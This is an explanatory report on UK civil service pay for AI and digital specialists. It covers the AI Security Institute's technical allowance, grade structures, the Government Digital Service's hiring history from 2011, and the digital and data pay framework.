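# How the UK AI Security Institute and the British government pay for technical specialists

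## How civil service pay works and why AI specialists fall outside it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's research body on the risks of advanced AI. It tests AI models, sometimes before their release, and needs machine learning researchers and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. AISI is part of a government department, so it employs its staff under pay rules written for a much larger and mostly non-technical workforce. Those rules set salaries by grade, or level of seniority, and take little account of what a skill would earn elsewhere. AISI still advertises technical jobs at up to about £145,000, a director's salary on the ordinary scales. More than half of that top package is an allowance paid on top of the salary for the grade.

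### The grades

The most junior civil service grades are administrative assistant (AA) and administrative officer (AO). The grades above them, in ascending order, are executive officer (EO), higher executive officer (HEO), senior executive officer (SEO), Grade 7 and Grade 6. The senior civil service (SCS) is the small group at the top.

The median civil servant earned £37,820 in April 2026 (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Statistics*). The table gives the median for each group of grades. It also gives the published London pay ranges for policy staff in the AI Opportunities unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which was AISI's employer at the time.

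| Grade | Share of the civil service, 2026 | Median salary, April 2026 | DSIT range in London, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA/AO | 24.5% | £28,020 | |
| EO | 26.1% | £32,140 | £27,380 to £33,765 |
| HEO/SEO | 31.3% | £43,930 | HEO: £33,015 to £40,110 |
| Grade 7/Grade 6 | 16.7% | £65,830 | Grade 7: £54,415 to £64,995; Grade 6: £67,250 to £79,440 |
| SCS | 1.5% | £95,540 | |

The SCS has its own pay bands, which are the same in every department. Under the UK government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026), deputy directors (Pay Band 1) earn £86,000 to £117,800, directors (Pay Band 2) £105,000 to £162,500, and directors general (Pay Band 3) £135,000 to £208,100. The SCS is the only grade without a London weighting (Markson, *Average salary for SCS lower in London than rest of England*, 2025), and in March 2025 its median salary in England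 was slightly lower with London included than without it.

Pay rises slowly for people who stay in the same grade. Senior civil servants gained a form of pay progression in 2026, worth between £750 and £4,000 depending on their band, performance rating and place in the pay range. The FDA, the union for senior officials, welcomed this in *Pay progression for Senior Civil Servants is welcome*, but called progression for the other grades its "top pay priority" after two decades without meaningful change. Staff who want a substantial rise therefore seek promotion, and managers who want to offer one try to place the job in a higher grade. Jack Worlidge of the Institute for Government, a think tank, says departments promote officials earlier than they otherwise would and advertise jobs at higher grades because inflation has eroded pay. According to Markson, Grades 6 and 7 grew from 9.7 per cent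 of the civil service in 2016 to 16.7 per cent in 2026.

Regrading works less well for AI specialists. A researcher who knows how to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities may manage nobody and hold no budget. The grade with a salary close to what they would earn outside government is director, and a director's job is to run a large part of a department.

### Who sets the pay

Below the SCS, each department sets its own pay within annual limits from the Cabinet Office, which manages the civil service. The main limit in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) is a 3.5 per cent increase in a department's total bill for wages and salaries. The increase is calculated as the cost of the year's pay changes divided by what the same staff would have cost without them. A department with a baseline of £20 million can therefore spend up to £700,000 on its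 pay award, and it can give some staff more than 3.5 per cent if others get less. The department's minister approves the plan, and the department then negotiates it with the trade unions.

To exceed the limit, a department needs a "pay flexibility" case, which normally requires the agreement of the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister who controls public spending. A department citing recruitment problems must show that they severely threaten its services and that pay is the cause, and must find savings to cover the cost in the medium term. A quicker route, which officials can approve without a minister, is open to groups of fewer than 500 staff, but it allows less than one percentage point extra. A 4.5 per cent rise for someone at the top of DSIT's 2025 Grade 7 range is about £2,900. For 2026-27, the Cabinet Office also refused to consider flexibility cases for capability-based pay,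 which rises with assessed skill. The one standing exception is the scheme for digital jobs.

For senior staff, by contrast, ministers set pay across the whole civil service. They take advice from the Senior Salaries Review Body (SSRB), an independent panel, but need not follow it. In 2026 the SSRB recommended 3.5 per cent on base pay. Jones (2026), the Cabinet Office minister responsible, told Parliament on 21 May that the government accepted the panel's recommendations "in part". Government Business' *Performance-related pay for senior civil servants* reports that ministers gave 2.5 per cent and put a further 1 per cent of the senior paybill into progression linked to performance.

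A department has little freedom to set pay itself. It needs Cabinet Office approval to pay a director more than £162,500, even where the sum is too small to involve the Treasury. The AI Security Institute's top job also follows the standard scale. Its mid-2026 advert, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500, which is the Pay Band 2 range with the previous year's minimum.

### Salary, bonus, allowance and pension

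Base salary is the part of pay tied to the grade. The civil service calls a rise in base salary "consolidated" because it carries forward into every later year.

A bonus is a one-off payment for performance. Departments fund bonuses from a pot set at a fixed percentage of the paybill, so a 1 per cent pot on a £20 million paybill provides £200,000. In the Senior Civil Service, an in-year award can be no more than £10,000, and one person's bonuses for a year cannot exceed £25,000 in total unless the Chief Secretary to the Treasury agrees. Bonuses are a weak hiring tool because they depend on work the candidate has not yet done.

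An allowance is a regular payment on top of base salary for a particular role or skill. The SCS has one called the Pivotal Role Allowance, and its terms show why allowances appeal to budget holders. It is attached to the post rather than the person, it does not count towards the pension, and the department must stop paying it when the holder leaves or the role is no longer critical. Departments may use it only to keep an experienced person who is likely to leave, so it does not help with recruitment. They should consult the centre before spending more than 0.5 per cent of their senior paybill on it.

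The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a separate allowance, called the technical talent allowance or technical allowance. On its *Careers* page, AISI tells applicants that "base salary" and "technical talent allowance" are civil service terms, and that the allowance is part of their normal pay, to spend as they like.

The split between base salary and allowance does affect the pension, because AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary only. For a job paying £100,000, the employer adds £28,970 a year if the whole sum is base salary, but £14,485 if half of it is allowance. The job with the allowance costs the government less and is worth less to the employee, so an AISI package is not equivalent to a director's salary of the same size.

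A department can often vary an allowance when it cannot vary a salary, mostly because changing a salary range affects everyone on it. If DSIT had raised its Grade 7 range to suit machine learning engineers, every other Grade 7 on that range could have expected more, and the extra cost would have recurred each year, with pension contributions on top. The department can limit an allowance to those engineers and, if the terms allow, withdraw it later without cutting anyone's base salary.

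The Cabinet Office counts new allowances, and increases in existing ones, towards the yearly limit of 3.5 per cent. It excludes allowances under the digital and data pay framework once it has approved a department's business case for them.

### AISI's place in government

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November, at the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out its role, which was to evaluate advanced AI systems, research safety and share what it learned. It would not be a regulator and would have no say over whether a company released a model.

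The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on issues such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

Throughout this period AISI was a directorate of DSIT, as its website describes it, which made it an internal division of a ministry and not a separate public body. The website's description is now out of date, because in July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and shared its functions among other departments. AISI went to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet and AISI's page on the government's website. The same reorganisation created an agency to run services such as recruitment and pensions at arm's length from ministers, but AISI was not among the functions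 listed for it and remains part of a department.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its *About* page that it is designed "like a startup in the government". In mid-2026 the page listed £66 million of funding a year and more than 100 technical staff. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, an October 2026 speech, the minister for AI also put the number of technical experts at over a hundred (Narayan, 2026). Several of AISI's senior recruits had led teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so these companies are among the employers whose pay it has to consider.

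It does not match that pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government "despite offering lower salaries than the private sector". They give no figure with this remark, and comparing salaries alone would be incomplete. AI companies commonly give staff shares, which the civil service cannot do, but the civil service puts nearly 29 per cent of salary into a pension, which few private employers do. AISI's top advertised package gives some indication of the pressure on it to pay more. At about £145,000, the package is more than 80 per cent above the maximum of DSIT's 2025 range for Grade 6, the highest grade below the SCS.

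### What a hiring manager can do

The digital and data pay framework, often called the DDaT framework after Digital, Data and Technology, is the obvious starting point for most technical vacancies. It lets a department pay skill-based allowances, set by assessment, in digital, data and cyber jobs that are hard to fill. The department usually funds these by cutting its use of contractors and agency staff. But the jobs have to match a standard set of roles, and research into whether an AI model would deceive its overseers may not closely resemble any of them.

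A department in that position can seek its own special allowance, such as AISI's technical allowance, or try to pay a very high salary. If the salary is above £174,000, the department generally needs the Treasury's approval before it advertises the job.

Ministers, but not hiring managers, could also put the work in an arm's-length body, a public body that a department funds but that runs at some distance from ministers. The Cabinet Office applies the pay remit guidance to these bodies too, except where they already have approved arrangements outside it. Senior executives in many of these bodies do not belong to the SCS, but their departments must still hold their pay rises to the same principles. An arm's-length body therefore has more freedom over pay only if the government agrees terms that allow it.

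Finally, the manager can get the work done without putting the specialist on the payroll. Consultants, interim staff and agency workers do not count in the paybill, so the 3.5 per cent limit does not apply to their cost. DSIT conceded in a May 2026 letter to MPs, summarised in Beyond the Vote (2026), that departments with a clear need and enough money may still be unable to recruit permanent digital staff, and may continue to rely on contingent labour instead.

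A secondment also avoids the pay scales, because the specialist works in government temporarily while still employed by an outside organisation. When AISI opened in 2023, companies and civil society groups had already expressed interest in lending it staff. Borrowing staff from AI companies would ease the salary problem but create a conflict of interest, because AISI tests those companies' products.

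## Building a technology team inside government: the Government Digital Service from 2011

The British government had brought outside technologists into a department before it created AISI. In 2011 the Cabinet Office set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) to build and improve online public services. GDS hired developers, designers and product managers on ordinary civil service grades while ministers were cutting budgets elsewhere. It changed how the government advertised technical jobs, selected candidates and equipped staff, but it did not change the pay scales.

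### From a review to a team

GDS grew out of a review of Directgov, then the government's main website. Martha Lane Fox, the government's UK Digital Champion, sent her findings to Francis Maude, the Minister for the Cabinet Office, in October 2010. *Directgov 2010 and beyond* (Lane Fox, 2010) called for "revolution not evolution". Lane Fox wanted a single website for all government services and a single team in the Cabinet Office under a chief executive for digital. She also projected savings, which the Cabinet Office's *Digital by default proposed for government services* put at more than £1.3 billion a year if 30 per cent of contacts with public services moved online, and £2.2 billion if half did.

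In *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter* (2010), Maude wrote that he was "minded to accept" the proposals in full. He asked officials to start recruiting an executive director. Before the director arrived, Chris Chant, the civil servant in interim charge, asked Tom Loosemore, who had helped with the review, to assemble a team for a prototype website. According to the Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2010*, Chant told him, "Get the people you need." The first four members started in January 2011. The team built the prototype in 12 weeks for £261,000 and launched it that May, according to *A GDS Story 2011*.

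Hiring at this stage could take days. In the Government Digital Service's *Moving on from GDS* (2013), a freelance designer recalled having to move other clients' work before starting, but still starting the next week. GDS later hired the team that built the prototype, which had in effect been their work trial.

Mike Bracken, who came from the Guardian newspaper, took over as executive director in July 2011, responsible for more than 100 staff. His salary was £142,000, according to The Register (2011), well below the £207,000 post of the government chief information officer who had resigned the year before. Liam Maxwell, the government's chief technology officer, earned between £140,000 and £144,999 as a director in GDS, according to Cabinet Office salary data for March 2015. The September 2012 data put him in the same bracket.

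In cash terms these salaries are close to the top package that AISI now advertises, although £142,000 bought more in 2011. Bracken, however, was paid to run an organisation, not to do research.

### How GDS hired

Bracken had to justify recruitment during austerity. In the Government Digital Service's *The second lever* (2011), he argued that long contracts with IT suppliers had left departments with "only one lever to pull" when they wanted to change a service. Staff who could build services would give departments a second. He compared the cost of these staff with the cost of telephone calls. Government services received at least 693 million calls in 2009-10, at an average of more than £6 each, and reported over 150 million of them as avoidable. On those figures, avoidable calls cost more than £900 million a year.

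GDS inherited staff from Directgov and several smaller teams, and most of them had to reapply for jobs in the new organisation in the summer of 2011. GDS then advertised for developers, product managers, interaction designers and technical architects.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) had ministerial backing but still had to follow the normal rules for permanent posts. *A simple guide to applying for a job at the GDS* (2012) described a "fair and open process" with selection on merit. The process suited software developers badly. Candidates filled in a form with examples of how they met each "competency", the civil service's term for a required ability such as leadership or teamwork. Recruiters gave extra points for specialist skills, but the rules barred them from seeing a CV. They received applications only after the advert had closed, and aimed to hold interviews two to three weeks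 later.

Applicants complained, and within three weeks GDS was trying out a shorter application for developers. It consisted of a CV and a written statement of suitability (Government Digital Service, *Trying out a new application process for developers at GDS*, 2012). By July 2015 GDS had dropped the statement too. It still assessed candidates against the civil service competencies (Government Digital Service, *Applying for a job at GDS*, 2015).

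GDS also asked practitioners to choose their future colleagues. *Blurring boundaries* (@psd, 2012), by a newly hired technical architect, describes sitting on three-person interview panels soon after joining. Candidates answered the compulsory competency questions and worked through technical problems at a whiteboard. Developers also did a pairing exercise, in which two programmers work on the same code. The architect had waited a few weeks for his own interview, but he had signed the paperwork and was ready to start just over a week after his offer.

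By lunchtime on his first day he had a building pass, an email account and a MacBook Air, and had turned down an iPhone. Staff had no assigned desks and sat with whoever they were working with that day. They published most of their code, so he had experimented with some of it before he joined. Some civil servants resented his account. One commented that people in similar but "less well remunerated" roles were working with outdated technology.

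From 2013 GDS offered its methods to other departments through a Recruitment Hub. The Government Digital Service's *Talent scouting* (2013) described how the hub wrote template job descriptions, advised on salaries and helped to sift and interview senior candidates. One reader objected that the templates could exclude civil servants capable of learning the work. The hub also approached candidates directly and used specialist recruitment agencies. The Government Digital Service's *100 technical hires* (2014) reported that more than 100 digital and technology experts had joined departments in 12 months, including former executives from Credit Suisse, Electrolux and Vodafone.

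### Power over other departments

Maude's support mattered most in GDS's dealings with the rest of government. Bracken told Ross (2015), in *Mike Bracken, former head of the Government Digital Service (GDS)*, that he did not see how such a unit could begin "without a strong political lead". He credited Maude with providing political cover and securing controls over departments' technology spending.

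The controls took effect in March 2011. A department that wanted to spend more than £100,000 on a digital project had to apply to GDS at key stages and show how its plans met GDS's standards, and GDS could refuse. Departments came to submit about 500 requests a year, according to *Digital transformation in government* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending auditor. The controls therefore let a fairly small group of specialists influence projects they were not building, and produced savings that GDS could set against its own costs.

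### Pay scales and contractors

GDS had no separate pay scale for technologists. In early 2012 it recruited developers to Band A, the Cabinet Office's equivalent of Grades 6 and 7, with a "total package" of up to £73,000. A GDS deputy director, replying to a question under the application guide, explained that this figure included the employer's pension contribution, so the salary itself was lower. One reader called the advert "very naughty". GDS had also advertised product manager jobs at £90,000 in October 2011. In *GDS on the hunt for Product Managers* (2011), a blogger suspected that this figure, too, included pension and other benefits.

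The problem continued under Bracken's successor, Stephen Foreshew-Cain. In 2016 he suggested that digital staff could move outside the traditional grades, according to Civil Service World's *Whitehall's digital staff could break free of traditional grade structure*, but the Treasury's tight limits on pay still applied. The digital and data pay framework came later.

GDS grew quickly all the same. The National Audit Office's staff figures are full-time equivalents and include interim workers.

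| Financial year | GDS staff | GDS budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2011-12 | 173 | £19.8 million |
| 2012-13 | 228 | £36.9 million |
| 2013-14 | 345 | £61.4 million |
| 2014-15 | 493 | £90.8 million |
| 2015-16 | 653 | £96.2 million |

GDS estimated that interim staff made up about a fifth of its workforce until March 2015, but it held no data on them for those years. The share peaked at 41 per cent in the first three months of 2016, when GDS was expanding its work on systems for the whole of government. Flood (2017) reported that spending on temporary IT contractors rose from £28 million to £44 million, and that the Cabinet Office blamed GDS's heavy use of interims in 2016-17 on a shortage of civil servants with the right IT skills. Better adverts and interviews had evidently not produced enough permanent recruits to keep up with GDS's growth.

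### Savings and results

GDS reported that its spending controls saved £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016. It claimed another £0.6 billion in savings from wider initiatives, such as moving departments' websites to GOV.UK, the single government website.

The National Audit Office accepted that the controls had saved money, but in 2013 it judged that only 41 per cent of the savings were likely to last. The government's internal auditors gave "moderate assurance" on the savings figure for 2015-16, because it relied on projections in business cases and nobody could confirm the savings until the projects ended. The controls also took a lot of specialists' time. Requests for up to £1 million took up 47 per cent of the time that GDS staff spent on controls in 2015-16 but produced 1 per cent of the savings.

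These sums are a poor measure of how well GDS hired, since much of the money came from its power to refuse other people's projects. A better test of what technologists could build inside government is GDS's "exemplar" programme to redesign 25 heavily used services. By March 2015, 15 of the services were live and five more were in public trials. GDS had enough data to compare costs and benefits over ten years for 22 of the 25. Benefits exceeded costs in 12 cases, and costs exceeded benefits in 10. In nearly two-thirds of the exemplars, the new online service had not improved the older systems behind it.

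Overall, the auditors found that GDS had "successfully reshaped government's approach to technology and transformation", and that departments had widely adopted its working methods. They also found that it had struggled to redefine its role as it grew. GDS's recruits could build a good website quickly, but replacing a department's old computer systems, and the procedures that depended on them, also required the department's cooperation.

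### The departures of 2015

Bracken announced in August 2015 that he was leaving for the Co-operative Group. Pearson noted in *Where next for digital transformation?* that within about a week GDS also announced the departures of Loosemore, by then deputy director, the directors of strategy and design, and the head of user research. Civil Service World reported that Michael Beaven, who had run the exemplar programme, followed them.

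Ten senior civil servants left GDS in the year to April 2016, a large number for an organisation that had 21 senior posts at the end of that year. Only one had left before 2015. *GDS suffering brain drain* (Flood, 2017) took these figures from a BBC freedom of information request, which did not establish how many of the ten had moved elsewhere in government.

Bracken at first gave fatigue as his reason for leaving. In Civil Service World's *Mike Bracken speaks out on GDS exit* (2015), he cited the "stresses and strains" of the job and said the next stage, with a plan and a team in place, did not need his leadership. He denied reports that the government had rejected his proposal for technology shared by all departments, but warned that abandoning a strong central team would be "incredibly regressive". By December he was blunter, telling Ross that the civil service had been "highly resistant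 to the internet". Maude, who had protected GDS, had by then moved to another department.

In *Keep calm and carry on*, Foreshew-Cain (2015) presented the change as an orderly handover, comparing digital reform to a relay in which some people had run their stretch. He wrote that he had already been running GDS for a year and had the new minister's full backing. A reader asked whether there was ever a "right time" for all the best staff to leave at once.

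Exhaustion, conflict with departments and the loss of Maude explain the timing of the two men's departures better than money does. Neither gave pay as a reason, and the Treasury continued to fund GDS, giving it £455 million over four years in the November 2015 spending review.

Personal loyalty probably made the losses worse. Bracken and Loosemore had been writing together about reforming government since 2000. Civil Service World reported that Bracken hired Loosemore, the former directors of strategy and design, and a former GDS technical architect at the Co-op. "Probably didn't help, me taking a few," Bracken told Ross. Foreshew-Cain left in the summer of 2016, after less than a year in charge. Manzoni (2016), in *From John Manzoni*, praised him for making GDS "a mature operational organisation" after its start-up years.

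### GDS and the one-in-ten ambition

GDS later became part of DSIT and was still there when the Prime Minister broke up the department in July 2026. GDS describes itself as a team of more than 1,000 specialists, and it now includes the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for the public sector.

In January 2026 the government published a *Roadmap for Modern Digital Government*, which covers the years to 2030. By then it wants one in ten civil servants to work in technology and digital roles, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). A planned digital campus in Manchester, with room for thousands of these staff, is meant to help. DSIT also listed a failure to build enough digital skills among its main risks. Departments could move towards the one-in-ten goal by retraining officials or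 filling junior posts, without attracting many more of the experts who are hardest to hire.

GDS can now pay technologists an allowance on top of their salary, but it is modest compared with AISI's. The Government Digital Service's *Product Manager* (2026), a Grade 7 advert from June, offered up to £70,834 in London on a base salary of £61,620. The allowance was therefore at most £9,214, or 13 per cent of the total, compared with more than half in AISI's top package.

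### How far the comparison with AISI holds

Like GDS, AISI began as a temporary team with strong political support. GDS's selection methods should also work well for AISI, since an experienced AI researcher can judge another's work better than a general recruiter can. Good working conditions matter to staff at both, although AI researchers will care more about computing power and access to unreleased models than about their laptops.

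GDS's financial case for hiring is harder to make for AISI. Bracken could promise that developers would pay for themselves through fewer phone calls and cheaper contracts. If AISI's work helps to prevent a disaster, no department's budget will show a saving, so ministers have to decide what AISI's knowledge is worth to them.

GDS was also filling jobs that were common outside government and that nearly every department needed. It could write one job description for a product manager and share it widely, and hire from newspapers, banks and retailers or bring in freelancers when permanent recruitment failed. By contrast, few employers need someone to test whether an AI model would help make a biological weapon, and several of those that do are AI companies.

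Demand from departments also let GDS's specialists change jobs within government. Kevin Cunnington, for example, moved from Vodafone to the Department for Work and Pensions and then, in August 2016, to lead GDS. AISI researchers have fewer places in the civil service to find similar work.

In its early years, GDS could use Maude's spending controls to refuse a department's spending request. AISI has no such power over AI companies and relies on agreements with them for early access to models. Its staff need enough technical standing for those companies to take their findings seriously, so losing a few respected researchers could do more damage to AISI than a similar loss would have done to GDS in those years.

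## Pricing a job on the digital and data pay framework

Since about 2020, the digital and data pay framework has let departments pay technologists more by adding an allowance for skill, without changing their grade or base salary. It covers hard-to-fill digital, data and cyber jobs below the senior civil service. The framework is a form of capability-based pay, so two people in the same grade can earn different amounts if one has shown more skill.

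### From role to salary

GDS, which runs the pay framework, takes its job definitions from a public catalogue of technical roles called the Government Digital and Data Profession Capability Framework. The catalogue describes jobs and skills but contains no salaries. A hiring manager starts by looking in the catalogue for the role that best fits the work. The *Data scientist* entry, for example, describes someone who explores and visualises data and makes recommendations on complex problems, often in a team with other specialists.

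The manager then chooses a level within the role, which largely determines the grade. In vacancies listed by Manchester Digital, an industry association, the Cabinet Office advertised for a software developer at senior executive officer (SEO) grade, and the courts service advertised for a senior software developer at Grade 7. For some newer roles, including machine learning engineer, Government Digital and Data lists the grades departments commonly use for each level.

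Each role also has a set of skills. Government Digital and Data's *Skills A to Z* divides every skill into four levels: awareness, working, practitioner and expert. For example, a person at awareness level in accessibility (making services usable by people with disabilities) can help fix problems under someone else's direction. HMRC, the tax authority, tested candidates for a data and machine learning engineering job on programming, data engineering, the data development process and communication with non-technical colleagues.

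Departments run the assessment themselves. The Home Office does it after the interview, according to its *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)*. The successful candidate accepts a provisional offer, then has ten working days to assess themselves online, with evidence, against six skills named in the advert. The department takes up to ten more working days to decide the candidate's proficiency level, while security checks continue. Candidates therefore have to accept the provisional offer before they know what the job will pay.

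New recruits from outside the civil service start on the minimum base salary for the grade. The Home Office adds an allowance, up to a maximum total that depends on the person's grade and proficiency. These are its figures for 2026-27:

| Grade | Minimum base salary outside London | Minimum base salary in London | Highest total with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEO | £49,850 | £53,850 | £57,400 |
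| Grade 7 | £62,732 | £66,732 | £80,400 |
| Grade 6 | £76,879 | £80,879 | £95,600 |

The highest total pay is the same everywhere, so the maximum allowance is lower in London to offset the London weighting. A top-rated Grade 7 recruit can receive an allowance of up to £17,668 outside London but only £13,668 in London.

The allowance does not count towards the pension and is not a contractual right. The Home Office reviews it every year, can cut or withdraw it at any time, and stops paying it if the holder moves to a job that does not qualify.

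Other departments have offered less. The Cabinet Office's software developer job in the Manchester Digital listings paid £47,670 to £51,690 in London, plus an allowance of up to £4,537. The courts service's senior developer job paid £63,343 to £70,725 in London, with no allowance listed. HMRC offered £45,544 for its data and machine learning job, plus a pension contribution of £13,194. These adverts are not all from the same year, so small differences mean little.

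Departments also use the process for jobs building AI tools. *No10 AI Engineer*, a 2026 Cabinet Office advert for a job in the Prime Minister's office, offered training to candidates who lacked some of the skills, but said their pay would reflect their technical experience under the "DDaT allowance process".

### Two machine learning engineers in the same grade

Suppose the Home Office hires two machine learning engineers from private companies at Grade 7, both outside London, in a role that qualifies for its allowance. Each starts on a base salary of £62,732. After assessment, the first engineer receives no allowance. The second reaches the highest proficiency level and receives an allowance of £17,668, for a total of £80,400. The second engineer earns 28 per cent more with the same job title and grade, although the department contributes the same amount to both pensions. The Home Office's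 guide does not give the targets for the proficiency levels in between.

The pay gap between the two engineers can shrink even if neither is reassessed. If the Home Office raised base salaries by 3.5 per cent the following year but kept the target at £80,400, the first engineer would gain £2,196. The second engineer's base salary would rise by the same amount, but the allowance would fall to match, so total pay would stay at £80,400 and the only gain would be a larger pension. To preserve the reward for skill, the department has to raise its targets along with its salaries.

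The value of a good assessment also depends on the employer. In January 2025 the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body, advertised a Senior Machine Learning Engineer post at £57,954 to £65,400, plus up to £9,000 "depending on technical assessment". A recruit on the minimum salary with the full allowance would have earned £66,954, about 16 per cent more than one without it.

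### How the framework developed

The framework began with six roles: service designer, software developer, infrastructure engineer, technical architect, security architect and data scientist. Civil Service World's *Government digital pay framework being revalorised to meet market trends* dated the framework to about 2020 and reported that departments could pay allowances of up to £10,000 to people in these roles at SEO grade and above.

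The original list did not include machine learning engineers, and neither did the catalogue for several years. The Central Digital and Data Office's *How we're continuously improving the Digital and Data Capability Framework* (2024) announced the role in September 2024. Until then, a manager who needed a machine learning engineer had to classify the job under a related role, such as data scientist or software developer. The catalogue still changes often. In August 2026, for example, Government Digital and Data (2026) renamed the data ethicist role "data and artificial intelligence (AI) ethicist" and revised ten skills.

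Before paying the allowances, a department must agree a business case, including an estimate of savings, with the reward team in GDS and submit it for approval. The Government Chief People Officer, who heads human resources for the civil service, can approve the case if the jobs match the standard role profiles. The Cabinet Office usually expects the department to fund the allowances by employing fewer contractors, although it may accept clear evidence that the department will avoid future costs.

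The savings can be large compared with the allowances. Cat Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, told MPs in April 2025 that replacing 7,000 contractors and consultancy staff with civil servants could save up to £500 million a year. That is up to about £71,000 per person replaced, enough for four of the Home Office's largest Grade 7 allowances. But a department with few contractors can save little this way, even if it badly needs specialists.

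Thirty-five organisations had adopted the framework by 2024, including the Ministry of Justice, where it helped raise the technology workforce's total pay by £22 million in 2022-23. Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, said officials were recalculating the rates to match the market, but would not publish them because they were commercially sensitive. Candidates and researchers therefore have to piece the rates together from job adverts.

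In March 2025 the government approved an updated framework for use in every department, according to the Government Digital Service's *Digital, data and AI specialists*. The most that a specialist below the senior civil service could earn rose from £95,000 to £110,000. Little called this the first increase since 2016, in a letter quoted in *Growing digital profession will help government shed 7,000 contractors, Little tells MPs* (Trendall, 2025). The framework is usually said to have begun after 2016, so the £95,000 limit probably came from earlier pay arrangements.

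The Cabinet Office's 2026-27 pay guidance extended the role profiles to the government's cyber profession and added "Cyber" to the framework's name. Cyber teams clearly needed the change, since a third of their posts were vacant or held by contractors in 2023.

Senior officials have a separate arrangement. Civil Service World's *Government digital profession given licence to offer £45k a year extra* describes plans to pay Pivotal Role Allowances of up to £35,000 to deputy directors and £45,000 to directors in certain digital jobs. These payments depend on meeting agreed milestones, and specialists who are not senior managers cannot receive them.

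### Vacancies and failed recruitment

In March 2023, when the framework had existed for about three years, the National Audit Office examined the barriers to digital transformation and reported that 37 per cent of the government's digital, data and technology recruitment campaigns were unsuccessful. Vacancies had risen from about 3,900 to 4,100 between April and October 2022. Digital professionals made up 4 per cent of the civil service, compared with an industry average of 8 to 12 per cent.

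The auditors interviewed more than 40 officials and non-executive directors and reviewed internal documents. They took the recruitment figures from the Central Digital and Data Office, which then led the government's digital profession. They concluded that public sector pay did not attract the talent the government needed, but they also pointed to competition for the same skills among employers in all industrial countries. Many people thought the British market did not have enough specialists. If so, a bigger allowance would help one employer mostly at the expense of another. The auditors suggested that the government might have to scale back its digital plans to suit the staff it could get.

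The Central Digital and Data Office aimed to reduce digital vacancy rates to below 10 per cent by 2025. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending, states that around half of the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. According to Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025), the committee also found that 70 per cent of departments had difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills.

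The auditors' 37 per cent is the share of campaigns that failed, and the MPs' 50 per cent is the share of roles left unfilled, so the two figures do not show that recruitment got worse. A campaign to hire ten developers that finds six may count as a success even though it leaves four jobs empty. Judging the framework would require comparing departments that pay the allowance with those that do not, and neither figure separates them. The figures do show that the framework had not solved the general shortage four years after it began.

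The committee partly blamed uncompetitive pay and was "sceptical" that the planned reforms would close the skills gap "where previous attempts have failed", as quoted in The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*.

More recent figures show some growth in the digital workforce, but not how much of it came from better pay. In *Government Departments*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Murray (2026) put digital staff at 5.2 per cent of the civil service in October 2025, up from 4.9 per cent in April. Including cyber and some other digital jobs raised the October figure to 5.7 per cent. The government wants 10 per cent by 2030. If the broader share grew by 0.3 percentage points every six months, as the narrower one did, it would reach 10 per cent at the end of 2032.

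Emran Mian, the permanent secretary of DSIT, told the committee in July 2026 that officials would track recruitment and retention in priority digital and AI roles, along with adoption of the pay framework. Mian (2026) promised to publish more detailed data when it was reliable enough. He also acknowledged that the government had no clear forecast of how many AI specialists it would need.

### Uneven adoption and competition between departments

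Approving the framework for all departments barely increased the number using it. Thirty-six organisations had adopted it by May 2026, only one more than in 2024. An organisation may pay the allowance in only some eligible roles, so the count does not show how many technologists receive it.

GDS has advertised for a pay specialist to encourage departments to join the framework or use it for more of their jobs, according to Civil Service World. Another advert, the Government Digital Service's *Senior Pay and Reward Lead* (2025), was for someone to check departments' savings estimates and help new adopters with assessments. But GDS cannot make a department join. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises a letter in which Mian pointed out that GDS does not directly control hiring or pay in departments. He estimated that savings could reach £105.5 million a year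 if departments adopted the framework and replaced contractors. To achieve this, he said, the Treasury and Cabinet Office would need to align departments' incentives and, "where necessary, strengthen mandates".

Uneven adoption encourages departments to compete for each other's staff. A Grade 7 specialist at the Home Office can earn up to £80,400, while GDS's June 2026 advert for a Grade 7 product manager offered up to £70,834 in London. The jobs are different, but a technologist who qualified for both would have a strong reason to prefer the Home Office. Such a move fills one vacancy but creates another, and the taxpayer pays more for the same person.

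The Cabinet Office encourages departments to use their annual pay awards to reduce this "internal market for skills". In 2023 the National Audit Office described recruitment as fragmented, and the Central Digital and Data Office was planning a common recruitment standard with shared branding. Common adverts would help applicants find government jobs, but would also make differences in pay more visible.

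### The cost of assessment

Capability-based pay depends on someone judging each employee's skills. Government Digital and Data's *Research your new role* tells applicants that the allowance involves an annual assessment against the skills in the catalogue. If each assessment took half a day of the employee's time and half a day of an assessor's, a department with 1,000 eligible staff would use 1,000 working days a year on them, roughly the working time of four or five full-time employees. Much of that time would have to come from scarce specialists, since a general manager is poorly placed to tell practitioner-level skill in machine learning from expert-level skill.

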